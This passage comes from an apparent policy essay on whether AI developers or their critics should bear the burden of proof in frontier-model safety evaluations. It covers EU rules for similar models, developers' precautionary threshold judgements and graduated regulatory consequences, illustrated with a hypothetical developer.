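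The burden of proof also affects which tests developers choose to run. If critics must prove danger, a developer benefits from a short test that is unlikely to find any, whereas a developer that must prove safety benefits from a longer and better one. The developer also has the model, the training records and the staff to run the test, while critics may have none of these. All this favours putting the burden on developers.

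Under the EU's rules for similarly safe models, a developer must run the benchmarks and justify its conclusion to the AI Office, but unforeseen scenarios and unknown differences count in its favour. This fits poorly with the precautionary principle, which the Code's preamble endorses for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company concluded it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This caution can cause delays, because if a model has critical capabilities, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

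The objection to this approach is that safety may become impossible to prove as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. If every such doubt led to a ban, developers would have to withhold many safe models.

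Regulators can reduce this burden by making the consequences gradual. If Larkfield can't show that Heron Desk is similar enough to Heron 1, it should have to complete the full assessment with outside evaluators. If that assessment is also inconclusive, Larkfield could add safeguards or restrict access before a regulator considers stopping the release. Because the full assessment takes only a few weeks and some money, regulators can demand high severity before they let a developer skip it.
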